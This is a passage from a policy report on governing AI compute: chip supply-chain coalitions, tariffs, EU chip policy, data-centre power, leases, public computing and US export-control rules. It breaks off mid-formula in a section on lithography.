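- sensitive technologies, including materials, software and know-how, whose theft or transfer would give hostile actors a military, intelligence or economic advantage;
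- critical infrastructure, such as ports, communications, energy systems and the digital platforms that coordinate them.

They call protecting these a shared endeavour and resolve to set up working groups. The five proposed groups would cover policies that favour innovation, AI adoption in key sectors, supply chain cooperation, "safe harbors" and security hubs, and the security and resilience of AI. Participants at the meeting discussed what the groups could deliver in six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026).

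The text endorses diversification in principle, and a working group could eventually produce an early-warning system. But the text includes no spending commitments, creates no common stockpile and does not require members to share chips or materials in a shortage. No one can tell before a crisis whether members would help each other at their own expense.

Taiwan, the most important producer and home of the largest maker of AI chips, has signed neither declaration. On 27 January 2026 its representatives and American officials issued a joint statement endorsing Pax Silica's principles, but according to Focus Taiwan the statement did not address whether Taiwan would sign. Mondaq's guide describes Taiwan as a "participating non-signatory". Most of the members have no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, which probably explains the arrangement. The Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker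 of EUV machines, has not signed the San Francisco Declaration, the newest text, either, though the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* lists it among Pax Silica's members.

China's foreign ministry objected to "closed" groupings in AI and to dividing countries by ideology. A separate declaration, signed by nearly three dozen countries under Pax Silica in June 2026, may matter more for AI safety. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), the signatories committed to policies that favour growth over strict regulation of AI. A coalition with that commitment could still agree to track chips, but so far its members have focused on securing supply and denying others access.

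### American tariffs and the deal with Taiwan

Governments can use tariffs to pay for diversification without spending public money. Tariffs make imported chips more expensive, which pushes companies to build at home and leaves their customers to cover much of the extra cost. On 14 January 2026, Trump ordered a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips under Section 232, a law that allows tariffs on imports that threaten national security. Foley Hoag's *Trump Administration Adopts A Dual-Track Approach To Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026) notes that the tariff has many exemptions because Trump wanted to spare imports that help build up the American technology industry.

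The next day the United States and Taiwan announced a trade deal under which Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States and Taiwan's government would guarantee another $250 billion in credit. Hunnicutt's *U.S. and Taiwan reach trade deal* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States and threatened a tariff of about 100% on companies that did not build there. The investment figure includes $100 billion that TSMC had promised in 2025. The Decoder's *Taiwan agrees to $250 billion US chip investment as Washington cuts tariffs* reports that Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said the figure reflected companies' existing plans.

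The deal ties duty-free imports to American production. A company building a plant in the United States can import 2.5 times the planned capacity without paying Section 232 tariffs. Once the plant is running, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity. For a plant with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month, the company could import 50,000 wafers a month during construction and 30,000 afterwards. With the plant making another 20,000, the company's duty-free supply to American customers would stay at 50,000.

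Lutnick's 40% follows from the same formula. A company with a share *s* of its capacity in the United States can import 1.5*s* duty-free. The rest of its output, 1 − *s*, can all enter without tariffs if 1.5*s* ≥ 1 − *s*, which means *s* ≥ 0.4. TSMC is far below that threshold. The Decoder cites a Financial Times estimate that the company's planned American capacity at 2 nm and below equals only about 10% of its present worldwide capacity.

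A quota like this has value only if companies would otherwise have to pay the tariff. In May 2026 Cheng said that the United States had no timetable for broad chip tariffs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Taiwan gets preferential treatment for chip exports to US under MOU*. In September Lutnick said again that the tariffs were coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. The deal had also cut the general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%, but those tariffs later lost their legal basis. In July the United States replaced them with duties under another law, set at 10% for Taiwan, according to TechNews' *美 301 關稅 24 日上路，專家：對半導體產業影響有限* (2026). A company planning a fab that will run for decades cannot rely much on rates that change twice in a year.

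Tariffs can also raise the cost of the factories they are meant to attract. A 15% American tariff on polysilicon, the raw material for wafers, is due to take effect on 4 December 2026. Chip companies that invest in the United States can get exemptions, according to *Taiwan sees limited chip impact from new US polysilicon tariff* (Chuang, 2026).

In *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), the U.S. Department of Commerce credits the January deal for TSMC's latest expansion in Arizona. The threat of tariffs may well have helped, but so did demand from American customers.

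Taiwan has a reason to limit how much chip production moves abroad. Many Taiwanese believe in a "silicon shield", the idea that other countries will help defend the island because they need its chips. If that is right, moving production abroad makes a war less damaging to other countries and perhaps more likely. Critics doubt that China's decision to attack would depend on chips. Cheng insists that the deal is "not supply-chain relocation", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Taiwan says it will lead ‘democratic’ high-tech supply chain with US* (2026).

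### Europe's second Chips Act

The European Union adopted its first Chips Act in 2023, hoping to double its share of world chip production to 20% by 2030, but the share is still below 10%. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a replacement, Chips Act 2.0. European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) describes the first Act as too focused on building very large factories, with too little attention to design, packaging, materials and demand from European industry. In the worked example's terms, Europe had been trying to add logic chip capacity without checking whether logic was the scarcest step.

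The Commission still wants large factories. Draft plans seen by Bloomberg projected €120 billion of public and private investment by 2035, and officials were considering a €30 billion plant for AI and other advanced chips at 3 nm, according to Income Magazine's *UE estimează că are nevoie de 120 de miliarde de euro*. Much of the public money depends on an EU budget that governments are still negotiating.

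The proposal also contains emergency powers, which Pax Silica lacks. During a "semiconductor crisis" in the EU, the Commission could demand information from companies, require them to fill certain orders first and buy chips on behalf of member states. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), a crisis has to meet two conditions. A serious disruption of supply or trade must cause significant shortages of chips or materials and, under the 2023 Act, these shortages must prevent critical sectors from getting essential products.

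Priority orders only redistribute the existing supply of chips. They could have helped European carmakers get ordinary chips from European fabs, but not from Nexperia's plant in China. They would do little for AI, because Europe makes hardly any leading-edge processors and no high-bandwidth memory, and the Commission cannot impose them on fabs in Taiwan.

The plan to map supply chains and monitor them continuously is less dramatic but may be more useful. European Parliament Research's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026) lists poor information among the causes of Europe's weak preparation for crises. A map might have shown before October 2025 how many European cars depended on one packaging plant in China. But companies dislike disclosing their suppliers and stocks, and governments that learn of a shortage early may start hoarding. The EU institutions hope to adopt the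 law in the second quarter of 2027.

### Spreading production or keeping it easy to monitor

All of these policies spread chip production across more places, whereas Barnett recommends keeping it concentrated. He calls the concentration of the supply chain a "governance asset" that governments should actively preserve, because inspectors enforcing a future limit on AI would have few factories to watch. He thinks keeping production concentrated would be considerably easier than finding chips after they are sold. He also thinks concentration would be difficult to restore once lost, since a country that has learned to make AI chips will not readily give up that ability.

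One reason to disperse chip production is that an earthquake or a war could destroy the few factories that monitoring relies on, leaving only production that was already outside the system. Huawei's chips are a small share of the world's output today, but they would be a large share of new AI chips if TSMC stopped production. Concentration also gives hostile governments a target and gives the host government leverage over everyone else. The San Francisco Declaration's signatories hold that resilience comes from "diversified and trusted supply chains". War over Taiwan would also ruin the prospects for monitoring. Barnett warns that open conflict between the United States and China would make even basic diplomacy on AI infeasible.

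Even for supporters of restraint, a break in chip supply would be a poor way to slow AI down, because the slowdown would be unpredictable and would probably come in the middle of a war, when both sides would want military AI most.

How much diversifying chip supply conflicts with overseeing it depends on what is spreading. A TSMC fab in Arizona gives inspectors another site to visit but no new company to deal with. A new company such as Rapidus adds another set of records and another government. A country that can make its own lithography machines is a much bigger problem, because foreign governments can no longer stop it from building fabs by withholding equipment.

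A buyer needs every step of chip production to survive a crisis, so resilience requires spreading all of them. A monitor can count chips at any one step that every chip must pass through, so if logic fabs spread but advanced packaging stays with TSMC, inspectors can still count the chips there. But a single packaging site could also stop all production, as in the scarcest-step example. Governments can disperse some steps without making monitoring much harder, but full resilience would remove the last convenient place to count chips.

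Barnett argues that, at a minimum, governments should let chipmaking equipment spread only to countries likely to comply with a future verification system. This would allow new fabs in several places while keeping production open to inspection.

It is hard to say which countries qualify, because the inspection system does not exist and no government has had to accept it. Pax Silica instead selects members for trustworthiness. At its June summit, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau said that advanced chips must stay in the hands of trusted partners, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). A trusted ally may still refuse to let foreign inspectors into its factories, and so might the United States. India and Israel signed the San Francisco Declaration, but neither has ever joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the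 best-known agreement under which states open a strategic industry to inspection.

Governments could ask for commitments before they help. A country that wants EUV machines, a subsidised fab or a tariff quota has a reason to accept reporting duties, such as a register of every AI chip its plants produce. The American quotas already depend on verified production capacity, so officials will be collecting some of this information. A country could break its promise once the fab was running, but it would still need foreign spare parts and maintenance for its machines. This approach gives governments no leverage over China, so the register might cover plants in Arizona and Hokkaido but would leave out Chinese production, which American officials most want to see.

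## Power, sites and public computing

A company can own thousands of AI chips and still have nowhere to run them. The chips need electricity, a grid connection, land, and cooling. Governments control access to much of this, even in countries that make no chips.

### How much power AI data centres need

The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or about 1.5% of the world's total, and projected that they would use 945 by 2030. The 2024 figure equals a constant load of 47 gigawatts (GW). The world can manage that load, but a single AI site can need as much power as a city. xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the largest known cluster in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts (MW), according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

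Newer plans are far bigger. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes a 1.8 GW campus at Paducah, Kentucky, where the US government owns a former uranium enrichment plant. The campus could run about 900,000 chips at roughly 2 kilowatts each, including overhead.

Electricity is a fairly small part of the cost. Brookfield, the investment firm that will develop the campus, expects to spend about 30% of the $100 billion budget on construction and power and the rest on equipment such as servers and chips, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026). But power takes years to arrive. The Energy Department expects construction to finish in 2031, while POWER's *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site* gives 2032 for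 the full campus. A developer that waits five years for electricity misses several generations of chips, so a government can offer something valuable by shortening the wait.

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. A data centre's power usage effectiveness is the total power it draws divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. At a ratio of 1.15, which the US Army wants for data centres on its bases, every 100 MW of computing needs another 15 MW, mainly for cooling. Some cooling systems also evaporate large amounts of water.

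### Permits, grid connections and loans

A large American data centre needs approval from several levels of government. Mondaq's *Environmental Permitting For AI Data Centers* lists federal rules on air, water and endangered species, state permits for emissions and water withdrawal, and local zoning and building permits. Federal agencies have been speeding up their approvals, while many states and localities have become stricter. About three in five American adults opposed new data centres in their area in an August 2026 poll by the University of Pennsylvania (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*).

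The grid operator must also study whether its lines and power stations can serve the new load. A 2025 Texas law requires users that want 75 MW or more to pay for this study. Developers often apply in several places for one project, so these users must also disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in the state. New users of this size must let the grid operator cut their supply in an emergency.

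Such rules could be useful for AI oversight, although Texas wrote them to protect its grid. An application for 300 MW gives officials the size and location of a cluster years before the chips arrive. The ability to cut a cluster's power is a crude off switch that works on any make of chip. Backup generators would delay the shutdown, and a company that generates all its own electricity can avoid the grid, though it would still need fuel and usually an air permit.

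Ireland stopped most new data-centre connections around Dublin. Data centres' share of the country's metered electricity use had grown from 5% in 2015 to 21% in 2023, and the energy regulator feared that the grid could not keep up. From 2021 it told the grid operator to weigh each application against local shortages, and the operator said it expected to connect no more data centres in the Dublin area until 2028. In December 2025 the regulator set terms for new data centres. They must provide generation or storage to match their own demand and, after a transition period, get 80% of their electricity from new renewable sources in Ireland. These rules were made for grid reliability and climate policy, and they apply equally to video-streaming services and AI developers.

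Governments can also finance power generation. In November 2025 the US Energy Department lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose output Microsoft has agreed to buy for 20 years. At Paducah, private companies will pay for everything. NextEra Energy plans 2 GW of gas plants and up to 2.6 GW of batteries there. The batteries only store electricity, so with the campus at full load the gas plants would have at most 0.2 GW to spare for other customers. The partners include the batteries when they advertise 4.6 GW of dedicated generation. Kentucky's utility regulator must still approve the power contract, even though the site is on federal land.

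### Safety conditions on federal land

Permits are poorly suited to imposing AI safety conditions because the law behind them usually limits what officials may consider. An agency that issues air permits can refuse a plant for its emissions but not for the models its customers will train. A lease gives the government more freedom because, as the landowner, it can ask for almost any lawful terms and end the lease if the tenant violates one. But a developer that dislikes the terms can build on private land instead.

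President Biden tried this approach in his last week in office. Executive Order 14141, in the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), told the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three sites for data centres capable of training frontier models. Bidders had to describe the training they planned and how they would secure the site. The departments were then to write several safety and security duties into the leases, as far as the law and national security allowed:

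- Tenants would follow government standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, covering model weights as well as buildings and equipment.
- They would sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, to help it evaluate the models on the site for national security and other serious risks.
- They would report who had invested in the site and in the models, and limit the involvement of anyone the departments considered a security risk.

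The Defense Department also had a year to issue rules protecting the computing hardware on its sites, with penalties for violations. The evaluation duty was the most unusual requirement, because tenants would have had to give the government access to their models in return for access to land. It covered models that a tenant ran on the site as well as those it trained there.

Besides meeting security terms, the order required tenants to pay for enough new clean power to match their use hour by hour, and either to buy some American-made leading-edge chips or to plan to start using them. Tenants were also to aim to start construction by January 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of 2027. Companies might have accepted the security terms more readily without these other requirements.

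The Energy Department never tested the order's conditions on a bidder for its sites. It listed 16 candidate sites in the Federal Register in April 2025, but President Trump revoked the order on 23 July, and the law firm Perkins Coie dates the department's first call for bids on these sites to September. In *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House criticized the old order's "pages of DEI and climate requirements" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). The revocation also removed the order's security and evaluation terms.

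Trump's replacement, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Executive Order 14318, Federal Register, 2025), aims to get data centres built faster. It covers those that add more than 100 MW of demand or cost at least $500 million, as well as factories that make their components, including chips. It calls for loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and exemptions from environmental review. Agencies are to presume that federal aid below half of a project's cost does not by itself require such a review. A $10 billion data centre could thus receive $4.9 billion without the aid triggering a review. The order sets no standards for protecting model weights and does not require tenants to have their models tested.

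Later leases have brought back some security terms, mainly for the landlord's benefit. In November 2026 the Army invited bids for power plants, with optional data centres, at nine bases. Its first preference for any data centre is a secure facility that can handle classified work (National Law Review, *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases*). The developer must be able to supply the base within an hour of a power cut (Holland & Knight, *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals*, 2026) and keep it running for 14 days (Udinmwen, *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*, 2026). A building secure enough for classified work would also make model weights harder to steal, but it would not help the government learn what the models can do.

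Military leases of this type normally last up to five years and the government can revoke them at will, but the Army is offering 25-year leases, and the law lets it waive the right to revoke. Investors want that certainty before they pay for a power plant. If a government leaves a safety duty out of the original lease, it may therefore have to pass a law or wait decades to add one.

The U.S. Army has chosen companies to finance, build and run data centres at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, according to its *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*. At the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, the weapons agency NNSA has picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease, subject to safety and security evaluations. Because it is a former weapons site, "safety" probably refers to nuclear hazards rather than AI.

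### Public computing

In all these cases the state enables private companies to build, but with public computing it provides the service itself. It buys or borrows machines and gives researchers time on them, usually free and after a review of their proposals.

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) started as a pilot in January 2024 under the National Science Foundation. It combines time on government supercomputers with donations from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated its initial capacity at about 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A federal task force had recommended $2.6 billion over six years for a permanent version, far more than the pilot received.

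Britain's AI Research Resource consists mainly of two supercomputers. Isambard-AI in Bristol opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, and the smaller Dawn in Cambridge started with about 1,000 Intel chips. The government plans to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030.

The European Union buys supercomputers through EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU, member states and industry. EuroHPC has selected 19 "AI factories", which give researchers and small companies computing time and technical help. Its largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The EU also wants up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips and run by a public-private partnership.

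| System | AI chips | Compared with Colossus in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot | About 5,000 (H100-equivalents, 2024) | 2.5% |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 2.7% |
| JUPITER | About 24,000 | 12% |
| One EU gigafactory (planned) | About 100,000 | 50% |
| Colossus | 200,000 | 100% |

The comparison overstates how well the public machines measure up, because private companies have since built much larger clusters. It also leaves out some public projects. In October 2025, the US Energy Department announced that it would work with Nvidia and Oracle to build Solstice, a system with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

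A machine of this size can finish small training runs quickly but would be slow at the largest ones. An H100-class chip performs about 10^15 operations per second at best and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, all of Isambard-AI would need about 17 months for a run of 10^26 FLOP, a size the biggest private runs have already passed. Colossus could do the same run in about two weeks. Isambard-AI could finish a run of 10^23 FLOP in about 13 hours.

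Much safety research is closer to the smaller figure. Researchers who study a model's internal workings, or test whether its safety training can be undone, can often use open models and a modest number of chips. Public machines let them work without asking an AI company for permission or money. The NAIRR pilot made safe and trustworthy AI an early priority, and Britain's AI Security Institute has access to the national machines. But safety researchers compete for time with climate scientists and drug designers. Governments also use these machines to help local companies build better models, and a gigafactory would be large enough to add another competitor to the race to build advanced AI.

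Lack of access to private models is often a bigger obstacle to oversight than a shortage of chips. A regulator with 100,000 chips still cannot examine a private model if its developer refuses access. The evaluation duty in Biden's order addressed this problem, and public computing would have complemented it by giving officials somewhere to run their own tests.

Public ownership reduces dependence on cloud companies more than dependence on chip suppliers. A university that uses JUPITER no longer depends on an American cloud company, which could raise its prices or close the account. It still depends on Nvidia's designs, TSMC's factories and American permission to buy replacements. Choosing another designer helps only a little, because Dawn's Intel chips also contain parts made by TSMC, as does Rhea1, a European general-purpose processor intended for JUPITER. Installed machines would keep working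 if supplies stopped, but they would gradually fall behind.

### Whose territory hosts the compute

Biden's order aimed to keep frontier AI development in the United States. The Trump administration is also promoting large domestic sites. At another former uranium plant, in Ohio, a group led by Japan's SoftBank plans a 10 GW data centre. Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky* reports that a trade agreement includes $33.3 billion of Japanese money for the Ohio project's gas plants. But on the day Trump revoked Biden's order, he also signed one creating an American AI Exports Program, which the National Law Review describes as an effort to spread American AI technology worldwide. The programme supports packages of chips, data centres, models and software, partly with government-backed finance.

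The largest foreign projects are in the Gulf, where states have cheap energy, money to invest and the authority to approve sites quickly. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, almost three times the size of Paducah. G42, an Emirati company with close ties to the ruling family, is building it, and OpenAI is among the planned users. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns a similar company, Humain. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised each company to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. That many chips would fill only about 2% of the Abu Dhabi campus.

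Supporters argue that Gulf states will build data centres anyway, and that if America refuses to supply them, China eventually will. American chips and operators at least give Washington some influence over the sites. Critics answer that the host government controls the land, the guards and the electricity, so it could take over the hardware or help someone copy the model weights. The region is also exposed to war, as Iran's strike on Qatar's gas complex in 2026 showed.

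Inspectors would also need the host's consent to enter such a campus. As with chipmaking equipment, the best time to ask for that consent is before the first shipment.

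## Export controls on chips and chipmaking machines

Export controls let a government act before the first shipment, and they apply even to companies that don't seek public money or land. A seller who ships a controlled item without the required licence breaks the law. The United States has written most of the rules for AI chips, because American companies design most of the chips and supply software and machines that nearly every advanced factory needs. The Netherlands and Japan control much of the remaining machinery.

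### How a control works

An American exporter, or a foreign company handling goods under American jurisdiction, has to work through several steps:

1. Item. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology, each with a code. Code 3A090 covers AI chips and high-bandwidth memory, and 4A090 covers computers that contain the chips.
2. Destination. BIS sorts countries into groups. Group D:5 consists of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.
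3. End user. Some buyers need a licence wherever they are, because BIS has put them on its blacklist, the Entity List, or because their ultimate parent company is in a restricted country.
4. End use. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the buyer has a restricted purpose, such as building a supercomputer in China. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability.
5. Licence. The seller applies with a purchase order and the total computing power of the shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security generally licenses no more chips than the order lists.
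6. Review policy. BIS publishes in advance how it will treat each kind of application, with a presumption of approval, a case-by-case review or a presumption of denial.

A distributor in Taiwan would need a licence to send 1,000 Nvidia H200 chips to a data centre in Malaysia whose owner has a parent company in Beijing. The chips are on the export control list, and exporting them to Malaysia has required a licence since November 2026, but the Chinese parent would make one necessary anyway. BIS confirmed this parent-company rule in May 2026, after some traders had begun to act as if it had lapsed, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

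US law applies in Taiwan and Malaysia because of the foreign direct product rule, which the Bureau sets out in *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*. A product made abroad comes under US law if it meets two conditions. The maker must have used certain American technology or software, or a plant with essential equipment derived from such technology. The product must also be going to a destination, user or use that the rule names. Almost any chip from an advanced fab meets the first condition, since "essential equipment" includes testing machines. An early version of the rule for AI chips covered only goods bound for China or Macau, but the current version applies worldwide. A chip covered by US law remains covered after a foreign company builds it into a server.

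The rule has force because the supply chain is concentrated. BIS can threaten to cut off TSMC's supply of American machines and software, which TSMC cannot replace. The rule also formally covers products from SMIC, China's largest foundry, because SMIC owns many American machines, but American officials cannot inspect its fabs or collect a fine from it. The rule would not cover a fab that used no American technology.

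### How BIS measures a chip

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

The formula contains a 2 because a multiply-accumulate is two operations, a multiplication followed by an addition. Chipmakers' published speeds usually count both already, so multiplying the published speed by the bit length gives the TPP. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers, the chip does twice as many operations of half the length, so the TPP is the same.

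| Chip | TPP | Multiple of the 4,800 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 0.5 |
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 1.04 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 15,832 | 3.3 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 4.4 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 7.5 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 11.3 |

Since October 2023, every data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more has been in the most restricted class. Lower thresholds apply to chips with a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres. Without these, a company could avoid the limit by splitting one large processor into several small ones and joining them in the package. One of the lower thresholds starts at a TPP of 2,400. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a TPP of 2,368, which is 1.3% below that threshold.

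TPP doesn't measure memory speed. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, but it reads its memory at 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. That makes it good for running trained models, where memory speed is often the limit. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but its memory is 43% faster.

### How the rules changed

| Date | Main change | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for China for chips with both high computing power and fast connections, for supercomputers and for advanced fabs | Chinese weapons, military AI and surveillance |
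| October 2023 | TPP and density thresholds alone, the parent-company test and many more countries | Chips redesigned to fit the first rule, and sales through third countries |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory, more machines and a longer reach abroad | China's progress in making its own AI chips |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule, with licences worldwide, and a separate rule for foundries | Large clusters abroad, theft of model weights, and foreign foundries working for Chinese designers |
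| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200-class chips for China | A loosening that followed a presidential decision |
| November 2026 | Limits on rented compute, five more countries and stricter foundry duties; repeal of the Diffusion Rule | Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres and foundries |

The original reasons for the controls were military. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security pointed to China's effort to combine civilian and military technology. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it added that AI models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction. Neither reason concerns an AI system that its developer cannot control.

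The first rule restricted a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, so Nvidia could still sell China slowed versions of its restricted chips. It sold the A800, an A100 with its connections slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, and later the H800, an H100 slowed in the same way. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. BIS dropped the connection-speed test in 2023.

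Companies complained that the rules were too complicated and came too suddenly. One told BIS that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 rule, and another said it affected tens of millions of individual products. BIS simplified some of the calculations but refused to give long notice. It argued that a six-month delay would have let Chinese fabs buy the key machines and supercomputer builders stockpile parts.

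The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the export control that came closest to an AI safety measure. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it aimed to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted certain safety and security measures. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to require licenses to export chips and the unpublished weights of some advanced models. Most requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, so no one knows how well it would have worked.

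US policy on sales of weaker chips to China changed several times. In April 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Nvidia that even the H20 needed a licence, and in July the administration agreed to grant such licences. In January 2026 the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 and its equivalents with case-by-case review, subject to conditions. Supplying China must not delay orders from American customers or take foundry capacity away from them, and buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of those to American customers.

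The Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to licensing records that a House committee chair released (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). None had shipped by that date, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. Both Tencent and Alibaba are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which casts doubt on how strictly officials applied the military reasoning behind the controls.

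### Five more countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual statement as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. The rule is mainly meant to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad, but it also changes where chips can go and who can have them made.

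Exporters now need a licence to send AI chips, or servers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The requirement applies regardless of how the buyer plans to use them. BIS considers chips in these countries especially likely to end up with forbidden users. The four Asian countries had become leading importers of AI chips as sales to China got harder.

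Recipients with an American parent company are exempt from the licence requirement if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. According to National Law Review (2026), the report must list the buyers and their ultimate parents, the destination and any other end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The exemption favours American cloud companies, since Amazon can expand in Malaysia without waiting for a licence while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The reports will also give officials a regular record of new AI hardware in five countries, which could help with oversight.

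For the other applications, BIS will consider how effective the country's own export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement. That gives the five governments a reason to improve both. BIS can also add more countries to the list.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule restores older licence requirements for three groups of countries. Those requirements had been in doubt since BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. One of them affects the United Arab Emirates, home of the 5 GW campus, though Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports an exception there for transactions in which BIS has already approved everyone involved. The Diffusion Rule would have covered the whole world, but under its replacement an exporter can still send AI chips to Germany without a licence unless the buyer or the use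 triggers a requirement.

### Foundries and chip designers

A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips can try to design its own and hire a foreign foundry to make them. In October 2024, TechInsights found a processor made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC had made such processors for another Chinese company, Sophgo, which it then stopped supplying. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later estimated that Huawei had obtained more than two million of these processors.

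In 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on foundries and packaging companies, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. BIS presumes that any processor made with roughly 16 nm or newer technology is a restricted data-centre chip unless someone shows otherwise. They can do so if BIS has approved the chip's designer, if the designer meets BIS's criteria for an "authorized" designer, or if an approved packaging company vouches for the finished chip.

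Since November 2026, a statement about the finished chip has generally no longer been enough if the designer or its parent company is in a restricted country or one of the five newly controlled ones. BIS must have approved the designer, or the designer must count as authorized. Foundries also need a licence to send a restricted chip to any country if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized.

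These duties should be easier to enforce than limits on resale, because only a few foundries can make such chips and each knows its customers. But they also affect American allies such as Israel, whose designers cannot qualify as authorized. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for any Israeli designers that BIS has not yet approved. Israel had signed the San Francisco Declaration on trusted supply chains four days before the rule took effect.

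BIS can also restrict individual chip designers by adding them to the Entity List. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes how BIS added two Chinese AI chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. A foundry anywhere that uses American technology needs a licence to supply them.

### Controls on chipmaking machines

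Controls on chipmaking machines limit how many chips China can make for itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) sets them out in separate rules. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to supply Chinese fabs that make processors at 16 or 14 nm and below, ordinary memory at 18 nm or below, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. American citizens also need permission to work for such fabs.

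Lithography shows what these controls can achieve. The finest pattern a machine can print in one exposure follows from

half-pitch = *k* × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

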